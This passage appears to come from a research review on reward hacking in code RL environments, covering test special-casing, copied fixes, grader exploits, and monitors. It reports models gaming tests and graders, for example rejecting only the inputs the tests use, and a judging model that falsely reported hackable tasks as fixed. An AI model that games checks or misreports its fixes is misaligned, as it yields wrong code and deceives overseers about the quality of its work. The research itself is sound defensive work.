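Catching special-casing requires new test cases, which are hard to write automatically. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan had a model write tests to block known hacks of SWE-bench Verified tasks. A useful test must accept the reference solution and reject the hack. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some had simple mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place, and one expected the opposite of the documented behavior. Using such tests in training would penalize correct solutions.

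A second model judged whether the new tests blocked the hacks, and it was often wrong. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were mistaken. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference solution, and in the other 16 it accepted the hack. In one set of repairs, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were fixed, but only one was.

Rajan got much better results by running each test and keeping it only if it accepted the reference solution and rejected the wrong fix. A wider search of the SWE-smith training records had raised the number of confirmed wrong fixes to 324, and this method produced working tests for 290 of them. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

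A test written to catch one wrong patch may also catch others. On DeepSWE, Rajan wrote tests that rejected 12 patches confirmed to be wrong. The same tests rejected 19 more that had passed the original tests, although nobody has reviewed those 19. But each test applies to only one task, so it can't fix gaps in the tests for other tasks.

Careful human repair is slow and still leaves gaps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on a revision that repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the revised benchmark and hacked 23. In one, the code had to reject untrusted arguments, but the hack rejected only the two that appeared in the tests. Rajan didn't attack the original version in the same way, so it isn't clear how much the revision helped.

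Engineers can find some gaps in graders without using an attacking model. For tasks with numerical answers, Rajan corrupted the reference solution's output, for example by rescaling it or deleting values, and ran the result through the grader. Of 40 scientific tasks, five had graders that accepted clearly wrong output. Attacking models hadn't hacked any of the five.

### Penalizing copied fixes

Better tests can't catch copied fixes, so preventing copying takes other measures. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes removing later versions from each project's history and turning off internet access where the task didn't need it. Models still retrieved a solution in about 4% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall.

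The team therefore added a monitor that examines the commands and files in each attempt and lowers the reward when it finds a suspicious pattern. Unlike the fixed blocking rule for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the monitor changes during training. A reviewing model regularly looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor.

On three bug-fixing benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed by suspicious means in 28.57% of attempts on average. For the model trained with the monitor, the figure was 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without raising suspicion rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the team measured these rates with the same monitor it had used in training, so any hacks the model learned that the monitor can't detect would count as clean passes.

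### Where one repair is enough

Zeng and colleagues used similar methods to repair kernel graders and pass/fail graders, so the results for the two can be compared fairly directly. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate when told to cheat. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Original grader | After isolation | After repeated repair | After repeated repair, with the grader's code visible |
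|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% | 81.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% | 74.2% |

The first three columns suggest that speed graders are easier to repair. The kernel tasks share one grader, so moving the timer out of the generated code's reach protected all of them. Each command-line task has its own tests, and half of the SETA tasks still had at least one successful hack in three attempts.

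The last column shows that Claude cheated more often on KernelBench than on Terminal-Bench when it could read the repaired grader's code. The kernel grader still had serious flaws, but Claude rarely found them without seeing the code. A model in training usually can't see the code either, but it makes many more attempts, so it has more chances to find the flaws.

The kernel grader's advantage also comes partly from the tasks rather than the speed reward. Kernel tasks have a reference program that can calculate the right answer for any new input, so engineers can improve the correctness check for all of them at once. Speed rewards for ordinary software projects often lack this advantage. In GSO, Claude's patch that checked only three row numbers was fast but wrong, and catching it would take a new test for that task, because a more accurate timer would not detect the error.
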